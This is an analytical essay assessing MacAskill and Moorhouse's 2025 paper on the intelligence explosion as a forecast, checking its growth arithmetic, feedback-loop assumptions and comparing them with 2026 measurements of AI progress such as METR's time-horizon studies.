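# MacAskill and Moorhouse's "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" (2025) as a forecast

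## What the paper predicts, and on what conditions

An intelligence explosion is a period in which the abilities of AI systems rise very fast, on most accounts because those systems have started doing the research that produces better AI. Much of the writing about it concerns the danger that such systems escape human control. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, discusses the period's other problems and opportunities. It rests on a forecast that once AI does as much research as all human researchers combined, a hundred years' worth of technological progress will probably follow in about ten.

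MacAskill is a moral philosopher at Oxford and a founder of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. He and Moorhouse both work with Forethought, a nonprofit that, according to its front page, *How should we navigate explosive AI progress?*, researches how to prepare for many new technologies arriving in quick succession. Forethought published the paper on its website on 11 March 2025, and MacAskill (2025) submitted a 61-page version to the preprint server arXiv on 17 June. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) wrote in an online forum announcement that the paper sets the high-level agenda for Forethought's work. The forecast is therefore also the case for the organisation's existence, which is relevant when judging how confidently its staff state it.

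### Parity and the century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse define AI research effort as all the research-relevant thinking that AI systems do at a given time. They measure it by the number of remote human researchers it would take to contribute as much. Human parity is the point at which AI research effort equals the combined effort of all human researchers, of whom there are roughly ten million. In a footnote to the arXiv text, they explain that AI has reached parity when it contributes as much as doubling the number of human researchers would.

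In the body of the paper, though, MacAskill and Moorhouse describe parity as the point when AI systems can collectively do almost all the research-relevant thinking that humans can. This is not quite the same as counting equivalent researchers, because a huge quantity of AI work in programming and mathematics might be worth ten million extra researchers while AI was still poor at deciding which experiment to run. Anyone dating parity has to choose between the two measures, and parity could arrive years earlier by the researcher count.

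Parity also differs from artificial general intelligence (AGI). MacAskill and Moorhouse use an existing definition of AGI as AI that performs at or above the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. One such system would not amount to parity, because parity depends on how many systems are running as well as how good each one is.

MacAskill and Moorhouse explain the idea of a century in a decade by asking the reader to picture everything the world would have by 2125 if progress kept to the pace of the past hundred years, and then to fit all of it into ten years. They count scientific breakthroughs and new political or philosophical ideas as progress, as well as machines and medicines. In a podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, MacAskill seems to have set a slightly lower standard. He started from whatever the listener expects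 of 2125, and he doubted that the coming century, without AI, would be as impressive as the last one.

"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" applies the same compression to the past in a thought experiment where everything from 1925 to 2025 happens in the decade after 1925. The Manhattan Project would have started in October 1926, and the bomb would have fallen on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum.

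Faster technological progress causes trouble because people don't think faster to match it, and institutions keep their usual schedules. If everything sped up tenfold, nobody would notice and history would take the same course. "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" compares the problem to a version of the past century in which technology arrived on its actual dates but everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. As a small real example, it cites the US drug regulator, which held its key meeting on the Pfizer COVID vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because the law requires it to give 15 days' public notice.

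### Which claims anyone can check

The paper contains statements about 2025, predictions with dates, and predictions that apply only if something else happens first. The table sorts the main ones by when evidence for or against them could appear.

| Claim | Date or condition | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| AI research effort grows at least 25-fold a year, human research effort about 4% | Current rate, as of early 2025 | Measurements of the computing and efficiency trends behind the figure |
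| The length of machine-learning task that frontier AI can generally complete doubles about every seven months | Current rate, as of early 2025 | Repeated tests of new models |
| Countries are likely to make major new agreements on the use of outer space | By around 2027 | The diplomatic record |
| AI can automate many thinking tasks that take human experts up to a month | Three to six years, if the seven-month trend holds | Tests on tasks of that length, by 2031 |
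| AI research effort likely reaches human parity | Within two decades, possibly well within one | An agreed way of counting AI research effort |
| An intelligence explosion "may well begin" | Within a decade | Very little, given the wording |
| An intelligence explosion is more likely than not | This century | The rest of the century |
| AI that automates AI research sets off a software feedback loop (better AI software building still better AI software, without more hardware), at roughly even odds | After AI can do the work of AI researchers | The pace of software gains from then on |
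| A century in a decade is more likely than not | After parity, if nobody agrees to slow down | Ten years of technology after parity |
| An industrial explosion follows | After the burst of technology; no date or probability | Growth in factories, robots and energy use |

MacAskill and Moorhouse got the 25-fold figure by multiplying estimates of how fast AI is getting cheaper to run and how fast the stock of chips is growing, not by counting the research that AI systems did in 2024 and again in 2025. This makes the figure harder to check than it looks. Outsiders can test both estimates but still disagree about whether the product should be called "research effort".

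The central forecast has no calendar date. MacAskill and Moorhouse explain in another footnote that they mean ten years beginning soon after parity, not the decade from 2025. They also allow for a lag of a few years before extra research effort shows up as technology, which would delay the start. The decade would end in 2040 if parity came in 2030 with no lag, and in 2058 if parity came in 2045 with a three-year lag. An ordinary-looking world in 2035 would count against early parity, but it would not refute the central forecast.

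Some of the dated claims are also hard to prove wrong. "May well begin within a decade" is compatible with nothing having begun by 2035. Parity within two decades is the firmest dated commitment on AI as a whole, but the two versions of the paper differ on how soon parity is likely. In the arXiv text, MacAskill and Moorhouse call parity with the best human researchers "fairly likely" within "the coming years"; on the website, the same sentence has "the coming decade or two". Only the website text includes a warning that returns to scaling up AI models might very plausibly shrink. The longer range is the better one to judge the forecast by, because it fits the two-decade estimate in both texts.

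The forecast also has a political condition, since it describes a default path on which companies keep scaling AI and the world does not collectively agree to slow down. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that such a slowdown was the most plausible way for the forecast developments to come later than expected, and that many small restrictions might be enough to cause it, without a grand moratorium. As evidence, MacAskill said that governments often adopt similar policies without a treaty. No country has allowed human cloning, and after the Chinese scientist He Jiankui produced gene-edited twins, China jailed the scientist and stopped the practice. MacAskill expected pressure against any such restrictions to build, because the gains from breaking them keep growing.

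MacAskill also said in that interview that progress on this scale would probably be too fast, and he recommended slowing it. The paper describes ways to do this, such as requiring safety tests before companies release new models. If governments followed this advice and slowed progress enough, the forecast's condition would not be met and nobody could score the forecast.

### Uneven progress, and then factories

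MacAskill and Moorhouse expect some fields to speed up more than others. Progress would be quickest where researchers can do much of their work by reasoning or simulation, as in mathematics, computer science and computational biology. It would be slower where experiments are expensive or take a fixed amount of time, as in drug development and high-energy physics. In the interview, MacAskill gave the example of an ideal trial of how eating habits early in life affect lifespan, which would take about 70 years however clever its designer.

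This unevenness matters for judging whether the forecast came true. MacAskill and Moorhouse hold that overall progress depends on the average across fields, not on the slowest ones, so a century of progress in a decade could happen with no progress in medicine at all. That is a fair point about averages, but the result then depends heavily on how much each field counts. MacAskill seemed unsure of this too. He told 80,000 Hours that AI mastery of mathematics "really looks like that's just going to happen", then wondered how much even complete mathematical knowledge would change the world. He answered that it would probably change quite a lot, though maybe less than the atomic bomb did. If fast progress stays mostly in subjects that don't need experiments, reasonable people could disagree about whether the decade had contained a century's worth of progress.

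"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" argues that these advances would have physical effects through an "industrial explosion", a rapid and sustained rise in the rate of industrial growth. Machines have not produced this before because they have always needed people to work alongside them, so adding machines eventually leads to a shortage of workers. If AI and dexterous robots can do nearly all skilled labour, that limit disappears, and factories can build robots, more factories, and the chips to run them. Doubling the number of factories would then double output, and would more than double it if part of that output is AI that improves the next factory even slightly.

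MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that industrial output could then double every few years or even months. They say far quicker doublings may be possible, because fruit flies, which are small self-copying machines with brains, can double their mass in under a week. They don't claim to know the peak rate. They compare the general dexterity of robots in 2025 to that of an extremely drunk person, and say the start would be fairly gradual because people would have to help build the first capable robots.

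In the interview, MacAskill called the industrial explosion more likely than the software one. He found the argument that self-copying factories would speed up growth really strong, whereas Tom Davidson, a cofounder of Forethought who has modelled the software feedback loop in detail, gives that loop only a 50/50 chance. The industrial explosion depends on robots good enough to replace people, though, and the paper gives no date for those.

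### The grand challenges

Most of the paper is about what such a period would demand of people. A grand challenge is, loosely, a fork in the road for humanity. A footnote gives the exact definition, under which a development counts if the way people handle it shifts the expected value of all life that began on Earth by at least a thousandth of the difference between immediate, painless human extinction and a civilisation in which everyone is perfectly moral and works together for the best outcome. This covers more than existential risk, which the philosopher Toby Ord defines as a risk of destroying humanity's long-term potential. For example, a technology that let a totalitarian regime permanently seize 1% of all resources would qualify. Nobody can measure these differences in value, so the list that follows consists of MacAskill and Moorhouse's judgements about importance and is hard to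 score.

MacAskill and Moorhouse group the challenges they foresee under ten headings. They discuss AI takeover first, but briefly, because others have covered it at length. Under highly destructive technologies, they discuss engineered pathogens, much larger nuclear arsenals, and armed drones the size of a beetle, small enough that one for every person on Earth would fit in a large aircraft hangar. Concentration of power is a risk because even a dictator now needs soldiers and officials who might refuse an order, while an automated army would not. Value lock-in means making a group's views permanent, for example by staffing a state with AI whose loyalty never wavers.

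The heading "AI agents and digital minds" covers who is liable when an AI agent does harm and what people would owe to an AI that might be conscious. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that giving every copy of an AI a vote would give most political power to whichever system copied itself fastest. Space governance concerns claims to resources beyond Earth, which could let a country or company make a temporary lead last. Competitive pressures would favour whoever was least careful about safety or ethics. Epistemic disruption is damage to how societies reason. AI could argue very persuasively for falsehoods, and people might protect themselves by refusing to listen to any argument, including good ones. Abundance is listed as an opportunity that people could hoard or waste. The last heading is unknown unknowns, on the reasoning that somebody in 1925 who tried hard to foresee the next century would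 have missed many of its main problems.

An obvious objection is that only the first of these needs attention now, because a misaligned superintelligent AI (one whose goals conflict with human interests) would take over and make the rest moot, while people could ask an aligned one to solve the rest. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this argument in some cases. They see little point in preparing much for nanotechnology, which they expect to arrive late, or in searching by hand for drug candidates that AI will soon find faster.

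But some challenges arrive before superintelligence can help with them. A group trying to seize a country could use moderately capable AI, and this should be easier than a takeover by AI alone because the AI would be assisting people who already hold some power. Once that group controls the superintelligence, nobody else can use it to reverse the takeover.

Other chances to act close early. Countries are already setting norms for autonomous weapons, and the last major space agreement has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. Treaties take years to negotiate, and because politicians serve fixed terms, the people in office when superintelligence arrives may have been chosen long before. Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win, because a winner has no reason to share power. The United States and China, for example, might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of power and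 resources to a 20% chance of all of it, and so agree in advance to share.

Greg Colbourn, commenting under the announcement, objected that all this assumes somebody can align a superintelligence, which no one has shown. Colbourn put the chance of takeover at about 90% and wanted a global moratorium. Moorhouse replied by comparing one person who puts the chance of takeover at 60% with another who puts it at 1%. If preventing takeover and working on the other challenges are equally neglected and equally easy to make progress on, the first person should value work on the other challenges about 0.4 times as highly as the second does (40% against 99%). Colbourn repeated the calculation with 90% and got about 0.1, then added that the other preparations are redundant if only a ban would work. Moorhouse's calculation shows that a high risk of takeover need not reduce the value of work on the other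 challenges to nothing, but it does not address the view that alignment is impossible, and the paper does not try to persuade people who hold that view.

### How sure the authors are

The boldest wording is in Forethought's newsletter summary, which shares the paper's title. It opens by describing a century's developments in ten years, then says, "This is in fact what we should expect to see." It adds that the acceleration may well begin "before the decade is out", which most readers would take to mean by about 2030. The paper says "within a decade", which means by 2035.

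MacAskill told 80,000 Hours of taking "really quite seriously" the idea of human-level AI in the next three or five years, which stops short of predicting it. Some years earlier, MacAskill had argued that we are unlikely to live at an especially important moment in history, partly because technological progress had been so steady for a century. MacAskill's view shifted because, on the coronavirus, solar power and AI itself, working through the mechanics of the case at hand had done better than trusting long-run averages. MacAskill wished this informal tally had been more formal, and volunteered that superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, do not share many of these views. Three remembered successes are weak support for a forecast this large, though by 2025 MacAskill was relying at least as much on direct evidence about AI.

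After publication, one of the two authors replied online to a critic who had read the paper as support for AGI by 2030. The author wrote that the paper does not argue for this, and that AGI is unlikely by 2030 if it means either that technology advances ten times faster across the board or that no human beats the best AI at any thinking skill. The same author gave the software feedback loop a chance of maybe 40%, a little under the paper's even odds. The author called the main argument, that sustained AI progress after parity could greatly speed up technology and growth, "plausible, though not overwhelmingly likely".

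The reply's "plausible" does not strictly contradict the paper's "more likely than not", since a probability of 60% fits both. But people also use "plausible" for things they put at 20%, and it is much weaker than "what we should expect to see". The reply was also less confident about parity, adding "if it ever happens" to a milestone that the paper calls likely within two decades.

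## The arithmetic behind a century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that AI research effort will grow ten million-fold or more in the ten years after parity, and that it would have to grow only about ten thousand-fold to produce a century's worth of technology in that time. The gap is wide enough that several of their inputs could be badly wrong without changing the conclusion, though errors in a few could still change it.

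### Where 25-fold a year comes from

Since 2010, the computation used to train the most notable AI models has grown about 4.5-fold a year. This figure is rough, and the plausible range for 2022 to 2024 is 1.5-fold to 11.8-fold. Better algorithms also reduce the computation needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about three each year. Multiplying the two rates gives growth in effective training compute of over tenfold a year. GPT-4 used between 100,000 and a million times as much effective training compute as GPT-2, which OpenAI released about four years earlier and which mostly produced text that was grammatical but made no sense.

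The other half of the calculation concerns inference, or running a model after training it. In late 2022 GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens (fragments of words). By early 2025 a better model cost about four cents, a 500-fold drop in under three years, or roughly tenfold a year. The computing power available for inference was growing about 2.5-fold a year, judging by Nvidia's chips and AI companies' revenue. Multiplying the two rates, the number of AI researchers of fixed ability that the world could run was growing about 25-fold a year.

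MacAskill and Moorhouse think the 25-fold yearly estimate is too low. It leaves out improvements that developers make after the main training run. Anthropic informally estimated these at another threefold a year, which would raise 25 to 75. The estimate also assumes that developers use every gain to run more copies, when they could build smarter models instead. A little extra ability can be worth as much as many extra workers. In 1999, for example, Garry Kasparov won a chess game against tens of thousands of people who analysed and voted on each move, with four world-class players advising them.

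MacAskill and Moorhouse support the tenfold figure for inference by saying that doubling effective training compute roughly halves the computation needed to run a model, but their footnote implies a smaller gain. Developers usually get the best results by scaling a model's size and its training data together. A model half the size needs half the computation to run, but because it also trains on half the data, it needs only a quarter of the computation to train. The computation needed to run a model therefore halves when effective training compute quadruples. On that reasoning, tenfold growth in effective training compute reduces the computation needed to run a model by a factor of only about 3.2, and AI research effort grows about eightfold a year instead of 25-fold.

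The price data don't settle the matter, because only part of the price drop came from using less computation. The $20 model had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the four-cent one has 8 billion, so the computation per token fell about 22-fold, or about threefold a year, close to what the footnote implies. The rest of the price drop probably came from cheaper chips, better software for serving customers and thinner profit margins, and only some of those let anyone run more AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse do neither of these calculations, and the eightfold figure is the more cautious one to use.

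### How long the growth could last

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the largest training runs to grow about another 10,000-fold before electricity limits them, probably within a decade. They give two scenarios for the ten years after parity. In the conservative scenario, parity arrives just as those limits stop training runs from growing. In the aggressive one, parity arrives early and a software feedback loop follows.

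| | Rate in early 2025 | Conservative decade | Aggressive decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4.5x a year | No growth | 2x a year (1,000x in total) |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3x a year | 2.5x a year (10,000x) | 5x a year (10^7) |
| Inference compute | 2.5x a year | 2x a year (1,000x) | 2.5x a year (10,000x) |
| AI research effort | At least 25x a year | 5x a year (10^7) | 25x a year (10^14) |

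The aggressive scenario is less wild than its total makes it look, since it only keeps up the 2025 rate for another ten years.

The paper's text and tables don't always agree. MacAskill and Moorhouse's stated conclusion puts the low end of the range at ten billion-fold (10^10), a thousand times more than the ten million-fold in their conservative scenario. In a separate projection for the decade from 2025, a feedback loop brings the total to 10^16 in the text and 10^17 in the table, seemingly because the text rounds ten trillion down to a trillion. This second slip is harmless, but the first exaggerates the safety margin, and the footnote about the efficiency of running models shrinks that margin further. If that efficiency grows only as the square root of training efficiency, the conservative scenario's 10,000-fold gain from algorithms yields a 100-fold gain in copies, and the total drops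 from ten million-fold to 100,000-fold.

In an online exchange with one of the authors, a critic objected that the trends also depend on one another, since investors will stop paying for more chips if algorithms stop improving. The critic added that most technologies improve quickly at first and then slow down, as genome sequencing did. The author replied that computation for training had already grown about a hundred million-fold since the invention of the transformer, the design behind current language models, so it was reasonable to spread one's guesses about further growth over many more multiplications. The author also granted that GPT-4.5 had seemed disappointing and that the paper gives no specific reason to expect a new source of gains.

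This answer is fair for the trends in general, but less so for the conservative scenario, in which training runs stop growing while algorithms improve almost as fast as before. Researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments on ever more chips. If chips run short, algorithmic progress may well slow too.

### When better software builds better software

A software feedback loop would get around a shortage of chips, because AI would improve its own software on a fixed stock of hardware. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on how much software performance rises when total research on it doubles. If performance also doubles, each further doubling takes as long as the one before. If performance quadruples, each doubling takes about 30% less time than the last. If it rises only 1.4-fold, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and progress soon looks flat.

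A self-sustaining loop requires each doubling of research input to at least double software performance, over many doublings. Most technologies don't meet this condition. The first successful office photocopier, which Xerox released in 1959, saved researchers trips to the library, presumably including those designing Xerox's next photocopier, but it didn't start a self-sustaining loop of improvement.

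MacAskill and Moorhouse give AI roughly even odds of passing, based on a survey by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, which found that doubling research effort generally more than doubled performance in several kinds of software. The critic pointed out that the survey covered only four kinds: computer vision, learning by trial and error, and programs that solve two standard types of mathematical problem. All are much narrower than the work of an AI researcher, and the data covered only ten years for computer vision and four for learning by trial and error. The author replied that returns need not diminish faster in a broad field, because a narrow one, such as checkers programs, may run out of good ideas sooner.

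Later work hasn't added much independent evidence on this point. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden guess that the loop has about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten. But they say they draw heavily on estimates that Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024. An earlier analysis by Davidson and Daniel Eth also draws heavily on those estimates. According to a summary of the forum post *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, the evidence hints at increasing returns but rests on weak data and poorly specified models.

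MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that language models need very roughly 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a human uses by adulthood. They compare a human lifetime of learning with the likely training run of a future GPT-6, which they assume would be as capable as a person. They expect the loop to stop eventually, but only at a learning efficiency far above the human brain's, partly because the rules for training AI efficiently imply that a brain our size should learn from 10,000 times more data than a lifetime provides. James Tillman, a research fellow at Forethought, doubts estimates based on those rules. According to the notes to Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), such an estimate implies that the ideal brain would be the size of a honeybee's and learn for a million years.

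Those notes also raise the practical problem that some of the biggest advances, including the transformer, pay off only at large scale, so automated researchers with small budgets for experiments could miss the next one. Eth and Davidson argue in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs cheaper and could keep doing so. But cheaper experiments would not obviously help researchers recognize an idea that looks useless in every small test. The conservative scenario does not depend on a feedback loop, so if the loop failed, only the fastest version of the forecast would be ruled out.

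### From researchers to technology

To turn research effort into technology, MacAskill and Moorhouse use an idea production function, an equation from growth economics that links the number of researchers to the rate of progress:

growth rate of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of technology, which economists usually measure as total factor productivity (TFP), or output per unit of labour and capital combined. S is the number of researchers and α is a constant. The exponent λ, which MacAskill and Moorhouse set at 0.75, accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work, so a hundred times as many researchers speed progress up only about 30-fold. The exponent β, which they set at 2.4, accounts for ideas getting harder to find, so each time the level of technology doubles, the same researchers make progress at about a fifth of their former rate.

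Both values come from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who estimated that research effort grew about 20-fold between 1930 and 2020 while technology advanced at a roughly constant rate. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention that λ may be closer to 1 for AI. Some of the apparent duplication among human researchers comes from less able people entering research as it expands, whereas copies of an AI are all equally able.

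If the number of researchers grows 4% a year, technology growth settles at 0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4, or 1.25% a year. Over a hundred years, that multiplies total factor productivity (TFP) by about 3.5. The forecast is for the same growth in a decade.

For progress to become ten times faster immediately, research effort must jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5. It must then grow 40% a year instead of 4%, because ideas would be getting harder to find ten times as quickly. Ten years of 40% growth multiplies effort by about 29, so the total increase is 21.5 × 29, or roughly 620-fold. Without the initial jump, effort would have to double about every year, increasing roughly a thousandfold over the decade.

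The conservative scenario provides a ten million-fold increase. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that this would raise TFP about 50-fold, equal to more than 300 years of ordinary progress. Solving their equation exactly gives 33- to 41-fold, or 280 to 300 years, which makes little difference. They add that much slower growth would still be enough, and their equation supports this: with half as many doublings, the decade still contains about a century of progress. Even if algorithms stopped improving and only the stock of chips kept doubling each year, the decade would contain 80 to 97 years of progress. This is a fairly strong answer to the worry that the trends would slow down together, at least before accounting for the need for experiments.

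MacAskill and Moorhouse's best-known comparison, that AI research effort is growing 600 times faster than human research effort, is less solid. They get 600 by dividing AI effort's yearly growth of 2,400% (a 25-fold increase) by human effort's 4%. Comparing percentages this way exaggerates the gap when one rate is so large. AI research effort doubles about every two and a half months and human effort every 18 years, so AI effort is growing about 80 times faster.

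They also write that if AI progress slowed by a factor of 100, total research effort would still grow far more rapidly than before. A hundredth of 2,400% is 24% a year, which is six times the human rate. But that growth would produce only about 19 to 27 years of progress in the decade, well short of a century.

The critic made a different objection, that the comparison includes every improvement in computing for AI researchers but only headcount for humans, who also get better computers and software. One commenter replied that human researchers may not gain nearly as much from extra computing power. Another noted that more computing power turns directly into more AI researchers, whereas people take decades to raise and train. The objection weakens the comparison more than the forecast, because Bloom's estimates describe how fast technology advanced while human researchers were getting better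 tools, so the equation's baseline already includes the effect of those tools.

### Experiments and equipment

The equation so far includes only the thinking that research requires. Researchers also need laboratories and test subjects, and some experiments cannot be sped up. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by raising the requirement from 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold.

A more formal version in a footnote splits research effort into thinking and physical inputs, such as equipment and manual work. It combines them in a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard economic formula in which more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. Thinking gets a weight of 70%, about the share of American research spending that goes on labour. If physical inputs don't grow, the required initial jump in thinking rises from 21.5-fold to about 80-fold, and the required growth after it rises from 40% to 57%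 a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse don't multiply this out, but 80 × 1.57^10 is about 7,400, close to their allowance.

That figure also assumes a sudden jump. If effort grows steadily, the same equation requires an increase of between 34,000-fold and 78,000-fold, depending on whether one counts the doubling of total effort at parity. The conservative scenario's ten-million-fold increase is far more than this, but correcting for running costs reduces it to 100,000-fold, which is only just enough.

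Physical inputs would probably grow, since anyone with millions of idle AI scientists would have a strong reason to build them laboratories. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect people to move into experimental work under AI direction, and robots to take over later. They argue that when experiments are scarce, it would be worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of human thought on designing the best ones. AI could also get more out of existing data and simulate some experiments that researchers now run physically.

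The Cobb-Douglas formula also favors the forecast in another way, because it assumes that enough thinking can make up for any shortage of equipment. The author who replied to the critic gave an example of why this might fail. If AI does a fifth of a researcher's work a thousand times faster but can't do the rest, the researcher gets at most 25% more done. By the same reasoning, if experiments take up 30% of a project and can't be sped up, even infinitely fast thinking makes the project only about three times faster.

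MacAskill and Moorhouse include a harsher model in another footnote and credit the idea to the economist Phil Trammell. AI researchers would first take on the work that many of them can do at once. As their numbers grew, less of that work would remain, until extra researchers could do almost nothing except wait for experiments to finish. In this model progress rises with the *logarithm* of research effort, so each tenfold increase in effort adds the same amount to the growth rate. A ten million-fold increase raises TFP growth from 1.5% to 19.6% a year, about 13 times the starting rate. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that this is close enough to ten times that the case "no longer seems clear", especially as the model leaves out ideas getting harder to find. Their 10,000-fold allowance would give only about eightfold progress.

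The case for a century of progress in a decade is a bit weaker than MacAskill and Moorhouse admit, because technology would reach 13 times its old pace only at the end of the decade. If effort grows fivefold a year, the pace over the ten years averages about seven times the old one, which gives about 70 years of progress instead of a hundred.

The table shows how many years of ordinary progress would happen in the decade after parity under each version. The figures come from solving the equations directly and aren't in the paper. The lower number in each range is the result if research effort starts at the level of humans alone, and the higher number is the result if it starts at double that.

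| Growth in AI research effort over the decade | Thinking only | Equipment fixed (Cobb-Douglas) | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive, 10^14 | 660–680 years | 430–440 years | 130–136 years |
| Conservative, 10^7 | 280–300 years | 170–183 years | 70–76 years |
| Conservative, corrected for running costs, 10^5 | 176–193 years | 103–115 years | 53–58 years |

The choice of model therefore matters more than most of the growth rates. Past data provide little help in choosing one, because research effort has grown only about 20-fold since 1930 and every column extrapolates to increases thousands of times larger. The logarithmic model seems too pessimistic for mathematics, where researchers rarely have to wait for experiments, and more realistic for drug development.

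The fast fields could also come to count for less in TFP. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that a sector that becomes much more productive can shrink as a share of the economy, as farming did, because people don't want much more of its output even at the lower price. If AI made mathematics and software nearly free, TFP could rise much less than progress in those fields would suggest.

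## Measurements of AI progress since March 2025

MacAskill and Moorhouse's 25-fold figure depends on trends in training compute, algorithmic efficiency, the price of a fixed level of ability, and the amount of computing power available for inference. The main studies of AI progress from late 2026 measure what models can do, so they test those trends only indirectly. The most informative is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave METR's staff access to internal data.

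Revenue is one sign of inference compute, and MacAskill and Moorhouse also used it. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion in annualised revenue by July 2026. Superforecasters had expected $90 billion by the end of the year.

| Input | Rate in the paper | Evidence from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
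| Training compute | 4.5x a year | METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's recent speed-up |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3x a year | METR saw estimates for Anthropic, but the company redacted them |
| Price of a fixed capability | Falls 10x a year | METR studied the pace of research, not prices |
| Stock of inference compute | 2.5x a year | Todd finds revenue ahead of forecasts, which hints at fast growth but also depends on prices |

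"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" estimates in a footnote that a GPT-6 on trend would use about 10^29 operations in training. This seems to assume that each whole-number GPT model uses about a hundred times the training compute of the last. GPT-4, released in March 2023, used roughly 2 × 10^25 operations. If training compute grew 4.5-fold a year from there, it would not reach 10^29 operations until late 2028. OpenAI had a GPT-6 by autumn 2026, when the same trend gives only about 4 × 10^27.

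This affects the estimate of how far a software feedback loop could go. The 100,000-fold gap between AI and human learning efficiency depends on the 10^29 figure. If a model as capable as a person needed only 4 × 10^27, the gap would be about 4,000-fold, and the loop could not go as far. But GPT-6 may not match a person, and some of the tests below are evidence that it doesn't.

### Time horizons

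METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon, usually the length of task that an AI completes half the time. MacAskill and Moorhouse cited a doubling every seven months, or 3.3-fold growth a year. METR's researchers had noted a possible speed-up in 2024, but from only six data points. They revised the estimate in early 2026. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the revision, reports that horizons doubled about every 3.5 months among models released in 2025, or roughly tenfold growth a year.

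The newsletter Understanding AI lists horizons of 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, four minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024 and three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026. By then METR was running out of tasks hard enough to tell the best models apart, and its confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published METR's next update in November, using a new test suite that includes much longer tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing the news site The Information, gives a doubling time of 3.6 months and a longest horizon of about a working week for models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, had predicted a horizon of only 24 hours by the end of 2026,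 with a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, but already thought this too conservative by March.

"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" forecast that AI would automate many month-long tasks within three to six years, between 2028 and 2031. A working month is about four working weeks, so moving from week-long to month-long tasks takes two doublings of task length. At 3.6 months per doubling, AI would reach month-long tasks by the middle of 2027, and even at the old pace of seven months per doubling, it would reach them by early 2028.

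But few people would call a task automated if the AI fails half the time. The horizon at an 80% success rate is much shorter. Todd predicted it would reach six hours by the end of 2026 and in October thought this was on track. A working month is almost five doublings from six hours, which would take until spring 2028 at 3.6 months per doubling. The paper's range therefore looks about right for fairly reliable work and a bit slow for work where someone can check the answer and try again.

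METR's time horizon trend seems more reliable than any single horizon estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. METR may have recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, a bias that ErnestScribbler couldn't test and that could change the doubling time too.

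Multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always add the same difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) fitted a more flexible model to 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that difficulty barely rises between two and 30 minutes. A tenfold increase from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours, and some of the progress between GPT-4 and o1 was easier than it looked. Above 30 minutes, equal multiples of length add roughly equal difficulty, so this effect doesn't explain away the gains of 2026.

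A bigger problem is that most of the tasks have answers a computer can check. METR's November update also included work that needs judgment, and the models did badly on it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems and that its researchers found none of the designs useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Choosing what to investigate is a large part of research, so weakness in this kind of work could delay parity under the stricter of the paper's two definitions, which requires AI to do almost all research-relevant thinking.

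Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark-based horizons with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. Naam extrapolates from benchmarks to a September horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. That is 133 times OpenAI's estimate for its own work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about nine minutes). The comparison overstates METR's error, because 26.7 hours is an extrapolation and Todd's figure for METR's own 80% measure is nearer six hours, though that is still 30 times OpenAI's estimate. Naam's critics reply that some of the real tasks may have been impossible, or that Anthropic may be well ahead of both companies.

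### METR's assessment of Anthropic

To look beyond public benchmarks, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

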